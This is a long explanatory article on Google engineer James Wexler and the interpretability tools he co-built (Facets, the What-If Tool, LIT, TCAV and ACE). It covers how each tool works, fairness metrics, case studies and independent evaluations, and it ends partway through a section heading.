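# James Wexler, software engineer in Google's People + AI Research group

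## Wexler's career at Google, from staff pages, bylines and talks

James Wexler is a software engineer known for Facets, the What-If Tool and the Language Interpretability Tool (LIT), three open-source programs he built with colleagues at Google. People who train machine-learning models use these programs to inspect the data that goes into a model and test its output. Much of his work is part of People + AI Research (PAIR), a Google group that studies how people work with AI.

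A machine-learning model is a program that derives its behavior from examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. One model Wexler has used in demonstrations predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Each example is one person's census record, and each fact in it, such as age or occupation, is a feature. Developers fit the model to one portion of the records, the training data, and check its predictions on a separate portion, the test data. This model is a classifier because it sorts people into categories. A model that outputs a quantity, such as a person's age, is a regression model.

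A slice is a subset of the data, such as everyone over sixty, whose members share a feature value. A model's good average score can hide a bad score on one slice. Interpretability is the study of why a model produces its outputs, either in a single case or across a class of cases.

Engineers need special tools partly because datasets are so large. A dataset can hold hundreds of millions of data points with hundreds or thousands of features each, as Wexler (2017) pointed out in *Facets*, and nobody can get an intuitive sense of that much data by reading through it. Engineers may not even look at the data. In their talk *Data visualization and designing AI*, Wexler's colleagues Viégas and Wattenberg (2021) described software engineers whose first instinct was to debug the program when a system went wrong. The speakers' motto was "debug your data first, not your program."

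Trained models raised a similar difficulty. Wexler (2018) wrote in *The What-If Tool* that finding out how a prediction would change if one fact about a person changed often meant writing code for that one model and question. This was slow and excluded people who do not program. Two years later, there were many techniques for analyzing language models, but each often needed its own software, and Wexler and Tenney (2020) wrote in *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)* that none was a "silver bullet". The posts describe much the same problem, that practitioners have simple questions about their data and models but getting an answer takes too much work.

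### Job titles and teams

Wexler signed the Facets post of 17 July 2017 as Senior Software Engineer on Google's Big Picture Team. He signed the What-If Tool post of 11 September 2018 as Software Engineer, Google AI, and the LIT post of 20 November 2020 as Software Developer, Google Research. He was a staff software engineer on PAIR according to the speaker biography for his April 2021 conference talk, *The Language Interpretability Tool*.

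Whoever wrote the blog bylines probably did not care much about rank. If this sequence of titles were accurate, Wexler would have lost his seniority in 2018 and then gained a senior rank within five months of the 2020 post. Staff engineers usually rank above senior engineers at large software companies, so it is a fair guess that he was promoted between July 2017 and April 2021, but we can't date the promotion from these titles.

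The team names are also poor evidence of moves. Big Picture was a data-visualization group inside Google Brain, then one of Google's main AI research teams. According to an undated notice at the top of the group's old website, Big Picture "is now part of" PAIR. The site shows a wide range of projects, including Facets, a small neural network that anyone can run in a browser, a map of attacks on websites, a timeline of musical genres, and a Google Sheets feature that draws charts automatically.

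In *PAIR*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2017) announced the initiative on 10 July 2017, a week before Wexler's Facets post. It brought together researchers from across Google, and its research was divided by intended users: engineers and researchers, who needed help building and understanding machine-learning systems; professionals such as doctors and farmers, who might use AI in their work; and everyday users, who should also be able to benefit from it. PAIR would publish research and release open-source tools, and Facets came out the same day. Wexler's three main tools all serve the engineers and researchers.

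For some time the names Big Picture and PAIR applied to the same people. Wexler wrote the Facets post as a member of Big Picture "working with the PAIR initiative". Less than six weeks later, Jana and Lovejoy (2017) described him and two teammates as "of PAIR" in *Exploring and Visualizing an Open Global Dataset*. UXPA Boston's 2019 conference biography, *Mahima Pushkarna*, placed Pushkarna, one of those teammates, in both groups, and according to Google's *Fernanda Viégas puts people at the heart of AI*, Viégas co-led both. "Google AI" and "Google Research" overlapped in the same way. Pushkarna was listed at Google AI in the 2019 biography and at Google Research in *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019), the academic paper on that program. Wexler may well have worked with one continuous group of colleagues while these names changed.

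### Collaborators

According to his speaker biography, Wexler "built a number of open-source visualization tools", which is accurate if "built" includes work done with others.

Mahima Pushkarna, a designer with a master's degree in information design and data visualization, worked on the interfaces. Wexler credited her with the user-experience design of the What-If Tool, and her biography lists Facets among the products she designed. In his acknowledgments, Wexler called Facets a collaboration between Pushkarna, himself and Jimbo Wilson, with input from the rest of Big Picture. Wilson later updated Facets for the What-If Tool, which uses it to display a dataset.

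Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas led that project. Both were senior staff research scientists at Google Brain, and they founded PAIR with Jess Holbrook, a user experience researcher. Jana and Lovejoy also name Holbrook as a leader of Facets. Wattenberg and Viégas later co-wrote the What-If Tool paper.

Tolga Bolukbasi co-authored the What-If Tool and LIT papers and worked on a tutorial that Wexler gave in 2020, but the credits do not describe Bolukbasi's part in any of the three. Ian Tenney, a software engineer at Google Research, shares first authorship of the LIT paper with Wexler. A footnote in *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) marks the two as equal contributors among eleven authors. Wexler and Tenney explained that LIT was a joint effort of PAIR and Google's Language team.

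Wexler was plainly one of the main people behind the What-If Tool and LIT. He is the first of six authors on the What-If Tool paper and joint first author on the LIT paper. Author order is a rough measure of who did what, but he also wrote or co-wrote the public announcement of each tool. The Facets acknowledgments credit Wexler, Pushkarna and Wilson equally, all working under the direction of others.

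### Talks

Wexler taught fairness researchers to use the What-If Tool at FAT*, an Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) conference in Barcelona on fairness, accountability and transparency in computer systems. The ninety-minute tutorial took place on the afternoon of 27 January 2020 (ACM FAT*, 2020). His co-presenter, Andrew Zaldivar of Google, had a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience and had used machine learning to combat abuse of Google's products. Zaldivar had also led a practical session on building fairness into AI systems in April 2019, listed in O'Reilly's *Put AI to Work* (2019). Bolukbasi, Pushkarna and Sara Robinson, also of Google, contributed to the tutorial.

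Wexler and Zaldivar planned a three-stage lesson, according to the abstract in ACM FAccT's *Hands-on Tutorials*. They would begin with the What-If Tool, running inside a Python notebook, a document that mixes code with its results. Participants would learn to spot imbalances in a dataset and to read partial dependence plots, which show how a model's prediction changes as one feature changes. They would also try strategies for making a model's decisions fairer across groups. The second stage would introduce SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method that gives each of the model's features a number for how far it pushed a single prediction up or down from a baseline. In the last stage, the presenters would use the What-If Tool and SHAP together.

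The What-If Tool and SHAP work well together because each provides information the other lacks. The What-If Tool might show that a model rates one group of people as high-risk far more often than another, but not what drives the ratings. SHAP values for individual members of the group can show which features raised their scores, perhaps the number of earlier offenses. A user can then edit that feature in the What-If Tool and see how the prediction changes. Neither tool can determine whether it is fair for the model to rely on that feature.

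PAIR has published a demonstration of this combination. Its model imitates COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will offend again, and classifies people as either low risk or medium-to-high risk. SHAP then calculates how much each feature contributed to each prediction. The ACM has posted a recording of the Barcelona tutorial on YouTube. A third-party course listing, Class Central's *Probing ML Models for Fairness with the What-if Tool and SHAP*, describes an in-depth demonstration by the two presenters.

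Wexler gave a talk on LIT fifteen months later, at a conference on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. NLP Summit's *Program* (2021) lists his talk as twenty minutes long, on 7 April 2021, the second day of an event devoted to healthcare. Most of the other speakers dealt with medical records, clinical documents or patient conversations, but Wexler's abstract does not mention medicine. It describes a talk covering the motivation behind LIT, some demonstrations and an introduction to related work from PAIR.

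Wexler's abstract suggests that he wanted the tool to help users find out which kinds of examples a model handles badly, whether a prediction reflects an unwanted assumption picked up from the training data, and whether the model behaves consistently when someone changes the style of a text, the tense of a verb or the gender of a pronoun. A hospital might ask the same questions about a program that reads doctors' notes, although Wexler doesn't make that connection in the abstract. The organizers offer recordings of the event's sessions on NLP Summit's page *Watch the NLP Healthcare Summit 2021 Now*.

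### The Bach Doodle and two groups of patents

Some of Wexler's work at Google had little to do with explaining models. He co-wrote a 2019 paper on the Bach Doodle, a web application in which a user writes a short melody and a model named Coconet adds the harmony. According to the abstract, reproduced on Google Research's *James Wexler* page, the team wanted Coconet to run in the user's browser, but its first version took more than 40 seconds to harmonize two measures of music. They cut this to 2 seconds by replacing the model's main calculations with ones that required less computation and storing its numbers less precisely. The application tested the speed of each user's device and sent requests from slow devices to Google's servers. Users made more than 50 million requests for harmonies in three days. The abstract does not break the work down by author.

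Patents suggest that Wexler also worked on two other projects. Patent Leaderboard, a third-party site, lists five Google patents under the name James Wexler. At least two cover generating charts from a table of data. Viégas and Wattenberg are among the co-inventors, so this is almost certainly the same Wexler. The subject also matches a Big Picture project, automatic charts in Google Sheets. At least two more patents cover predicting and summarizing medical events from electronic health records, and one of these has 21 other inventors. The chart patents date from 2023 and 2024, but patent offices often take years to grant an application, so Wexler may have done the work well before then.

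### Gaps in the record

Google Research lists Wexler's publications on his staff page but provides no biography. The latest ones listed are from 2024 and include several papers on tools for large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. We can infer little from the lack of later papers about whether he still works at Google, since an engineer can stay at a company for years without publishing and a staff page can go out of date.

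The staff page, bylines and speaker biography don't list his education, the year he joined Google or any jobs he held before that. The most recent job title in them is from April 2021, so his role in 2026 is unknown.

Wexler's blog posts and talk abstracts also contain no personal statement on AI risk or on how governments should regulate AI. The closest is his caution in the What-If Tool announcement that judging whether a model is fair takes careful thought about the whole context. He offered the tool's measurements as "a useful quantitative starting point".

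## Facets and the What-If Tool: how they work and what users found

Facets has two parts, Overview and Dive. Overview draws a small chart of each feature in a dataset, with statistics such as the average and the number of missing values, and can show two datasets side by side. Dive draws every data point separately and lets the user arrange and color the points by their feature values. Both run in the browser on the Facets demo website, so the data never leaves the user's computer.

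In the 2017 announcement, Wexler ran Overview on the census data and pointed out a fault in the labels. People who earned $50,000 or less were labeled "<=50K" in the training data and "<=50K." in the test data. The extra period is easy to overlook, but a program that compares the labels as text treats them as different answers, so it would mark correct predictions wrong. The developer might then spend days trying to fix a model that worked. Overview can sort features by how much their values differ between two datasets, and these labels differed completely because they had no value in common.

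Wexler's team used Dive on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small labeled photographs. They sorted the images into a grid, with a row for each label and a column for each model prediction. Among the images labeled "cat" that the model had classified as frogs, one actually showed a frog. A table of counts would have recorded this mislabeled image as a model error, and someone had to look at the picture to find the mistake.

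The period is a much more serious error than the mislabeled frog, because it could ruin the whole evaluation, while one bad label in a large dataset barely affects a model. Wexler's team chose both examples, so we can't infer from them how often Facets reveals something useful in an ordinary dataset. But they support his claim that debugging data is as important as debugging a model.

### Editing one person's record

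Even a clean dataset does not show what a model will do with it. The What-If Tool includes both parts of Facets and adds a connection to one or two trained models. Wexler wrote in the tool's 2018 announcement that good practitioners "act as detectives", and the tool lets them investigate a model by changing an input and seeing the new output. This method, called black-box probing, does not look inside the model, so it works with almost any kind but cannot show how the model arrives at a score.

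In their 2019 paper, Wexler and colleagues demonstrate the tool on 500 people from the census test data, comparing a neural network with a simpler linear classifier. The tool plots each person by the two models' scores. People far from the diagonal received very different scores from the two models, and the paper examines one of them, who had a capital gain of $3,411. The neural network gave this person a score of 0.336 for high income, below the classification threshold of 0.5, while the linear model predicted high income.

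Raising the capital gain to $20,000 and running the network again moved its score to 0.991. That seems sensible, since people with large investment profits tend to be well off. The tool can also find the counterfactual example, the most similar person for whom the network predicted high income. That person was slightly younger and worked longer hours but, oddly, had a capital gain of zero.

A partial dependence plot, which can cover one person or average over everyone in the dataset, explains this. For capital gain, the network had learned that a small gain indicates low income and a large gain indicates high income, while zero indicates neither very strongly. About 90% of the people in the data, both rich and poor, had a capital gain of zero. The linear model could only learn that larger gains always indicate higher income, or always lower income.

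The default settings could hide this pattern. The tool tests ten evenly spaced values between a feature's minimum and maximum. Capital gains in this data run up to about $100,000, so the tested values are about $11,000 apart, and a dip around $3,411 can fall between the first two. Users can set a narrower range by hand, but they need a reason to try it.

### Thresholds and five kinds of fairness

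The What-If Tool can pick the threshold at which a score counts as a "yes" from a cost ratio, which sets how bad a false positive is compared with a false negative. The default ratio of 1 treats the two errors as equally bad, so the tool picks the threshold with the highest accuracy on the loaded data.

When one kind of error is worse than the other, the better threshold can be the less accurate one. Suppose a false alarm counts as 1 point and a missed cancer as 5. A threshold with 2 missed cancers and 30 false alarms totals 40 points, while one with 8 missed cancers and 10 false alarms totals 50. The first is better because its total is lower, even though it makes 32 errors instead of 18.

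The tool can also measure performance on slices, including those that combine two features, such as sex and race. To show why combining features matters, Wexler and colleagues cite Buolamwini and Gebru, who tested three commercial image classifiers and found that all three did worst on darker-skinned women. For a model with yes-or-no outputs, the tool offers five strategies for setting thresholds across slices.

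| Strategy | How the tool sets the thresholds |
|---|---|
| Single threshold | One threshold for everyone, based only on the cost ratio |
| Group thresholds | A separate threshold for each slice, based only on the cost ratio |
| Demographic parity | Every slice gets a similar share of positive predictions |
| Equal opportunity | Every slice has a similar true positive rate |
| Equal accuracy | Every slice has a similar share of correct predictions |

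The true positive rate is the share of people who merit a "yes" and get one. Equal opportunity in this sense comes from Moritz Hardt, a researcher on fairness in machine learning, and his colleagues. *Playing with AI Fairness*, an essay Weinberger wrote as PAIR's writer in residence, quotes Hardt as saying that qualified people should have "an equal chance of being correctly classified".

Wexler and colleagues cite Hardt's paper, but in their table of strategies they define equal opportunity differently, as similar percentages of correct predictions among the people whom the model predicts to be positive. That is closer to precision, the share of "yes" predictions that are correct. Weinberger defines equal opportunity correctly at first, but makes a similar mistake when he compares it with equal accuracy.

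The two measures can lead to different conclusions. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women would repay. A lender approves 50 men, 40 of whom repay, and 15 women, 12 of whom repay. Precision is 80% for both groups, so the lender passes the test in the table. But 67% of the creditworthy men got loans and only 40% of the creditworthy women did, so the lender fails Hardt's test. Users can calculate both numbers from the counts of right and wrong predictions that the tool displays.

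Fairness definitions can also conflict when the model makes no mistakes. If the same lender had a perfect model, it would approve 60 men and 30 women. Everyone who would repay gets a loan, which satisfies equal opportunity and equal accuracy, but men get twice as many loans, which violates demographic parity. To reach parity at 45 loans each, the lender must turn away 15 men who would repay and approve 15 women who would not. Accuracy is still equal, at 85% for both groups, but this violates equal opportunity because every creditworthy woman gets a loan while a quarter of creditworthy men don't.

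The conflict arises because the groups repay at different rates, which no choice of threshold can change. The census data has the same problem, because men in it are much more likely than women to have the high-income label. So when Wexler and colleagues chose demographic parity, the tool raised the threshold for men and lowered it for women.

Weinberger thinks that no single definition of fairness is right and that people have to choose among them. Wexler was similarly cautious in 2018, when he offered fairness metrics only as a starting point. One of his demonstrations was a smile detector that the team had deliberately trained without examples from one part of the population, so that users could practice finding the bias. This is a reasonable exercise, but finding a planted bias is easier than judging a real system.

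### How the tool picks the nearest counterfactual

To find the most similar person with a different prediction, the tool calculates a distance between two people for each feature. For a numeric feature, it divides the difference between their values by the feature's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the values are. For a categorical feature, such as occupation, the distance is zero if their values match. Otherwise, it is the probability that two random examples from the dataset share a value for that feature, calculated by squaring each value's share of the dataset and adding the results.

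The tool then combines the distances for each feature. The default, L1, adds them up. The alternative, L2, squares each distance, adds the squares and takes the square root of the sum. Suppose two people are 4 years apart in age, the standard deviation of age is 13, and the distance between their occupations is 0.1. The age distance is 4/13, or about 0.31, so the overall distance is about 0.41 under L1 and 0.32 under L2. Wexler and colleagues made L1 the default because non-experts find it more intuitive, and added L2 because early users asked for it.

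Under the rule for categories, a mismatch on a feature with two equally common values adds 0.5 to the distance, while one on a feature with 500 equally common values adds 0.002. This is partly reasonable, since two random people will almost always differ on the second feature, so that difference is weak evidence of how unlike they are. But it also means changing a feature with many values barely affects the distance. Developers later let users avoid this by supplying a custom distance function, an option listed in the release notes for the 2.1 series of TensorBoard, the Google program that first housed the What-If Tool.

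### Design studies and case studies

Wexler and colleagues developed the tool over 15 months of studies with users. They recruited four teams and eight individuals at their company who were already building models. Participants first set up the prototype with their own model and data, then talked through what they were doing as they explored. The researchers interviewed them after they had used the prototype at work for two to three weeks.

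Two outside workshops followed the release. Five novices brought their own data to the first. More than 70 people came to the second, at Harvard's Institute for Applied Computational Science, where they worked through demonstrations and asked the team questions. A handout from Google PAIR for a workshop at ComputeFest 2019, probably the same event, offers models that predict reoffending, income, age and whether a comment is toxic.

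The team changed the design because of these studies. At first, moving a threshold slider immediately rearranged the data points on the screen. Users found this confusing and slow, so the team replaced the moving points with tables and curves.

The team also had to narrow its audience. Wexler wanted to open this work to non-programmers, and the designers at first hoped to reach journalists and activists. The tool removed most of the coding from the analysis, but users still needed a trained model and a dataset, which few people outside technical work have.

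Design studies of this kind help a team build a better tool, but they don't measure whether people understand their models better with it. The paper relies on three case studies to assess that.

In the first, a machine-learning researcher at a large technology company loaded 2,000 test examples and a model already in production. The partial dependence plot for one feature was flat for every example the researcher tried, although the feature should have mattered a lot. The cause was a bug that had kept the feature from reaching the model in production for some time. In his 2018 post, Wexler mentions a Google team that found its model was ignoring an entire feature, which may well be the same incident.

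The second case involved two versions of a model that predicted a patient's later health measurement from an earlier one. A software engineer noticed that the first version nearly always predicted higher values than the second. Plotting the training data revealed a bug that had swapped the first and last measurements. "The model was just solving a different problem," the engineer said, and the usual error scores had looked reasonable because the same faulty code had prepared the test data.

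Both cases are good evidence that the tool can help someone find a serious bug, because the engineers went on to find the faulty code. But the authors selected the cases and had no comparison group, so we can't tell how often this happens, or whether the same people would have found the bugs just as quickly with an ordinary chart. We also don't hear about anyone who used the tool for a week and found nothing.

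### The Boston police model

The third case is the most interesting but the least well established. MIT students in an information policy course took more than 150,000 records of Boston police encounters from 2011 to 2015 and trained a linear classifier to predict whether officers searched or frisked the person. Its inputs included the person's age, race, gender and criminal record, the date, time and place, and the officer involved.

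The students had not planned to look closely at the officers. But when they ignored the date and time, the nearest counterfactual for many encounters differed only in the officer's ID. They concluded that the officer mattered more to the prediction than age, gender or race.

Wexler and colleagues present this as a success and don't discuss the effect of their distance measure, but its formula implies that it would push the students toward this result. A police department has many officers, so a different officer ID adds almost nothing to the distance between two data points. If, for example, there were 500 equally active officers and the standard deviation of age were 13 years, changing the officer would add about as much distance as a ten-day difference in age. The nearest counterfactual will therefore tend to have a different officer, whether the officer affects the model's prediction a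 lot or only a little.

If two records differ only in officer, date and time, and the model gives them different predictions, at least one of those three inputs must affect the prediction. To isolate the officer's effect, the students would have needed to change the officer ID and keep the date and time the same. They did edit features by hand, but the paper doesn't report that test for officer IDs.

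Even a clean test of that kind would not show that the officer matters most, because the students looked particularly at encounters with scores near 0.5, where a tiny change can flip the prediction. A better test would change each feature in turn across many records and compare how much the score moves on average. Since the model was linear, they could also have examined its weights directly.

The model's results also may not apply to the police themselves, because the model only imitates decisions in the records, and the paper doesn't report how well it does so. If some officers worked night shifts in areas with more violent crime, their IDs could serve as a proxy for circumstances that the other inputs captured badly. The records leave out everyone the police chose not to stop.

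The students' fairness result has a similar weakness. Using an equal-opportunity analysis, they concluded that white people had the greatest advantage, Hispanic people a slight advantage, Black people a slight disadvantage and Asian people a significant disadvantage. But the "positive" outcome is a search or frisk, which hardly anyone wants. A true positive is someone the model correctly predicted the police would frisk. If officers frisked one group without good reason, predictions of those frisks would still count as correct. Equal true positive rates would show that the model identifies the people police frisked equally well in each group, but not that the police treat each group fairly.

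### An experiment with a comparison group

Independent researchers have since run the kind of test that the case studies lack. An earlier study, *Interpreting Interpretability* by Kaur, Nori and colleagues, found that data scientists over-trusted and misused two other tools, one of them SHAP. Of the 11 people observed in that study, only 4 noticed that missing ages had been filled in with the average.

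Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) studied the What-If Tool in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They compared 119 practitioners, in five groups, on the same census task. Twenty-three used the What-If Tool with SHAP, and 25 worked in an ordinary notebook without a ready-made interpretability tool. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions, such as which change to a person's record would flip the prediction.

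The What-If Tool group got 41.7% of the answers right and the notebook group got 59.2%. Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would average 40%. The tool's users spent about 5 minutes on the questions on average, against 20 for the notebook group, but rated the work as no less demanding. One user complained of "a ton of colors + words + toggles". Kaur and colleagues think the tool's complexity pushed people toward settling for answers that seemed good enough.

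The comparison isn't perfect. The notebook group could open hints containing useful code, and many of them wrote code and read documentation, which may have taught them more than any display would. The What-If Tool group was also working on someone else's model, had no bug to fix, and received a gift card that didn't depend on their answers. The engineers in the case studies knew what their models were supposed to do, which is probably why a flat line or a high prediction looked wrong to them.

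So the tool can be valuable to someone with a specific suspicion and a model they know well, but there is little reason to expect that just giving it to a practitioner will improve their understanding. Experience may also affect how people use such tools. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a study of 23 data scientists, found that curiosity drove novices, while experts were more cautious and cared more about efficiency.

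### The state of the code

PAIR has archived Facets, which makes its code read-only. The code last changed in May 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects. In August 2026, Google PAIR's *PAIR code* page listed Facets as an archive but not the What-If Tool, which was still open to changes.

Work on the What-If Tool has nearly stopped. Its latest release, version 1.8.1, came out on 12 October 2021, and RepositoryStats counted only six changes to the main code between January 2022 and February 2025. Wexler was still answering questions on the tool's Google Groups forum in October 2023. In a November 2022 thread he took part in, a user was told that there were "no plans to add new features such as this".

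TensorBoard's developers called the What-If Tool plugin "unsupported" in their release notes for version 2.13 and directed its users to LIT. In June 2026, Google's TensorFlow guide *Model Understanding with the What-If Tool Dashboard* still told readers to open the tool in TensorBoard. The notebook version remains available for download, and in November 2026 PyPI's *witwidget 1.8.1* page still listed the 2021 release as current.

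## Concept-based explanations and the Language Interpretability Tool: tests on chosen models

Black-box probing can show that a model's score rises when one input changes, but not how the model gets from the input to the score. It also works best when each input means something on its own, like age or occupation. An image classifier's inputs are the color values of single pixels, and changing one of them would reveal little. People want to know whether stripes matter to the prediction "zebra", but no single pixel corresponds to stripes.

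Wexler and six co-authors introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg et al., 2017). TCAV uses a neural network's internal activations to measure how sensitive a prediction is to a concept people can name.

### How TCAV works

A neural network processes an image in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. We can think of each list as a point in a space with many dimensions. To test the concept of stripes, a user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the striped points from the random ones. The concept activation vector is an arrow at right angles to that boundary, pointing toward the striped side.

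TCAV then takes photos of zebras and calculates, for each one, whether a tiny step along the arrow would raise the network's zebra score. Let $f(x)$ be the activations for photo $x$, $h$ the function that turns activations into a zebra score, and $v$ the arrow, with length 1. The sensitivity of the score to stripes is

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

The gradient $\nabla h$ points in the direction that raises the score fastest, so $S(x)$ is positive when the arrow points at least partly the same way. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos for which $S(x)$ is positive. If a step toward stripes raises the zebra score for 90 of 100 photos, the TCAV score is 0.9. A TCAV score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect.

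The TCAV score does not measure the size of the effect. A hundred tiny rises give a score of 1, while 60 large rises and 40 small falls give 0.6.

Even a meaningless set of pictures produces an arrow, so Kim and colleagues repeat the process with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. According to a footnote in *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021), the released code instead compares the concept's scores with those of arrows trained on random pictures. This seems the better check because it measures what chance produces instead of assuming that chance gives 0.5.

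Many results for two widely used image classifiers were unsurprising, such as the relevance of red to fire engines and stripes to zebras. But the concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron", and one racial group to "ping-pong ball", although neither network's labels included gender or race.

### A test with a known answer

To check TCAV itself, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written on each picture. The word always matched the picture in one training set and was wrong at varying rates in the others. They then tested the networks again on pictures without the words. A network that had relied on the words would do badly.

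TCAV's results agreed well with this test. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the picture concept had a high TCAV score. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the words became less reliable, and the TCAV score rose too.

The authors also showed 50 online workers salience maps from two of the networks. A salience map colors each part of an input, here each pixel, by how much it appears to affect the prediction. The workers correctly judged whether the picture or the word mattered more 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

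This is a bad result for salience maps, but the setup of the comparison favored TCAV. The workers had to interpret colored pixels, while the authors read TCAV's answer directly from a number. The authors also gave TCAV the right two concepts to compare.

The team tested a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For mild cases, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade. The model often graded mild cases as moderate, and the weight it gave these aneurysms is a plausible cause. A doctor who saw the result wanted the model to give them less weight in mild cases.

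### Finding concepts automatically

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody thinks of. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), Ghorbani, Wexler, Zou and colleagues tried to remove this limit for images with a method named ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation).

ACE takes about 50 photos of one class, such as police vans, and cuts up each photo three times, into 15 large pieces, 50 medium ones and 80 small ones. Large pieces can contain whole objects, while small ones may contain only a texture. ACE runs every piece through the network, groups pieces with similar activations, and discards pieces that fit their group poorly. Each remaining group is a candidate concept, perhaps tires or asphalt, and TCAV scores its importance.

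Wexler and his co-authors applied ACE to 100 classes from ImageNet, a large public collection of labeled photos. Thirty people looked at sets of six image pieces and picked the one that didn't belong. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for human-labeled concepts. Both results are close to perfect, so the test shows that ACE's concepts look coherent, but not that they are more coherent than the human-labeled ones.

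In a second test, people compared four pieces of one concept with four random pieces from the same class, and picked the concept as more meaningful 95.6% of the time. They agreed less about what the concept was, and on average 56% described it with the most common word or a synonym. For one set of pieces, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". A developer would need to know which of these the network detects, because a network that detects faces will fail on people seen from behind.

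These tests measure only what people see in the pieces. To find out whether the network uses them, Ghorbani and colleagues removed concepts from 1,000 new images. Without the five most important concepts, the network misclassified more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. It reached roughly 80% of its original accuracy when shown only those five.

The researchers also pasted pieces of each class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still classified more than 80% of these images correctly, while random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. This is good evidence that the concepts matter. It also reveals a weakness in the network, which apparently needs a zebra's skin but not its shape to recognize the animal.

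For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training photos the researchers checked.

### Concepts that a model encodes but does not use

Wexler, Schrouff, Baur and six others later found a serious fault in TCAV. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Each bar was red or green, but color had nothing to do with the right answer, and the network got every test image right. TCAV still rated color as significant in two of the network's three layers.

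The network had encoded color without using it. TCAV found a direction for color, and tiny steps along it changed the output only slightly, but consistently enough to pass the significance test.

To address this, Schrouff and colleagues combined TCAV with Integrated Gradients, which compares an input with an uninformative baseline, such as a black image, and divides the difference in the model's output among the input's features. They applied this method to a layer's activations and kept the part that lies along the concept arrow. With one choice of baseline, the result is the model's output minus its output after some of the concept is subtracted. Unlike the original TCAV score, this result measures the size of an effect and works for a single image.

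On the colored bars, the new method gave color a score near zero. Orientation scored about 50% for vertical bars and -50% for horizontal ones. The team got similar results on a dataset from earlier research, made by pasting random objects onto random scenes. They also knew which concepts should matter for that dataset.

The new method also raises doubts about TCAV's findings on bias. For basketball photos, the original TCAV scores were apparently strong, at 0.85 for gender and 0.91 for race. Under the new method, neither differed from chance. According to the paper, this does not prove the network is unbiased.

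In the later study, the ball mattered most, followed by the hoop, the floor and the jersey, whereas ACE had ranked the jersey first. Both rankings could be right, because the two papers used different networks. But ACE ranks concepts by their original TCAV scores, and all four game concepts scored exactly 1 in the later study, so those scores could not be used to rank them.

Schrouff and colleagues also asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a model would label each of 40 images a zebra. People with no explanation were right 69% of the time. Those who saw the concepts' importance for the whole class got 65%, and those who also saw scores for each image got 82%.

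The concept scores for each image may have revealed the answer. If the model gives an image a very low zebra score, no concept is likely to have added much to it, so concept scores that are all near zero suggest "not zebra". Some participants wondered whether they could read the scores this way. The improvement is real, but it may not mean that people understood the model better.

### Do concept scores stay the same?

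Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) identified three more problems in *Explaining Explainability*. The vector for a concept can differ between layers, so two layers can support opposite conclusions. It can also mix the concept with related ones, or depend on where in the image the concept appears.

Kim and colleagues' own examples show this mixing. When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to the concept "CEO", pinstripes came first, probably because CEOs wear suits. The arrow for "female" could likewise include clothing or kitchens, which would help explain its link to aprons. Nicolson and colleagues recommend ways to reduce all three problems, including displaying how concepts overlap and testing for dependence on position.

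The random pictures are another source of error. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) point out in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that a user could get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the variance of the concept activation vector is inversely proportional to the number of random examples, so using ten times as many cuts the variance to a tenth. They confirmed this on images, tables, text, and combinations of images and text.

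The TCAV score often does not stabilize in the same way. It counts only whether each effect is positive or negative, and photos with effects near zero keep switching between the two. Wenkmann and Garreau found that averaging several runs works better. Averaging ten runs cuts the variance of the score to a tenth, so a user with 2,000 random pictures would do better to divide them among many runs than to use them all in one.

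This partly supports the original paper, which already called for repeated runs. But averaging only deals with random variation, so it cannot separate "female" from "apron" if the example pictures mix them.

### LIT's interface and its "spec"

TCAV provides one kind of analysis, but in 2020 Wexler and Tenney argued that studying a language model requires several: explanations of single predictions, scores over a whole dataset, and tests with changed inputs. With their "silver bullet" remark, they argued for putting these in one place. LIT follows the What-If Tool but can also display a language model's internal values.

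LIT runs in a browser. The top half of the original screen holds a table of examples, an editor for changing them, and a map that places examples with similar internal representations close together. Tabs below show predictions, salience maps, accuracy figures and other displays. If a user selects a cluster on the map, LIT recalculates the accuracy figures for that cluster. Users can also compare two models, or two examples, side by side.

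LIT can also generate new examples by swapping words for their opposites, translating a sentence into another language and back to get a paraphrase, or searching for small changes that cause the model to make a wrong prediction.

The tool's Python backend runs the models and stores their predictions to avoid recalculating them. To add a model, a user writes a short piece of code with a "spec", a list of the types of data that go in and come out. For a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the spec lists two pieces of text as inputs and a set of probabilities as the output. The component that calculates accuracy checks the spec for probabilities, and the map appears only if the model outputs internal representations.

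With the spec, LIT does not need separate interfaces for models that label words, write summaries or classify text. But Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that, because LIT is not tied to one machine-learning framework, methods that work directly on a model's internals, such as Integrated Gradients, take more code than in specialized tools.

### Three demonstrations

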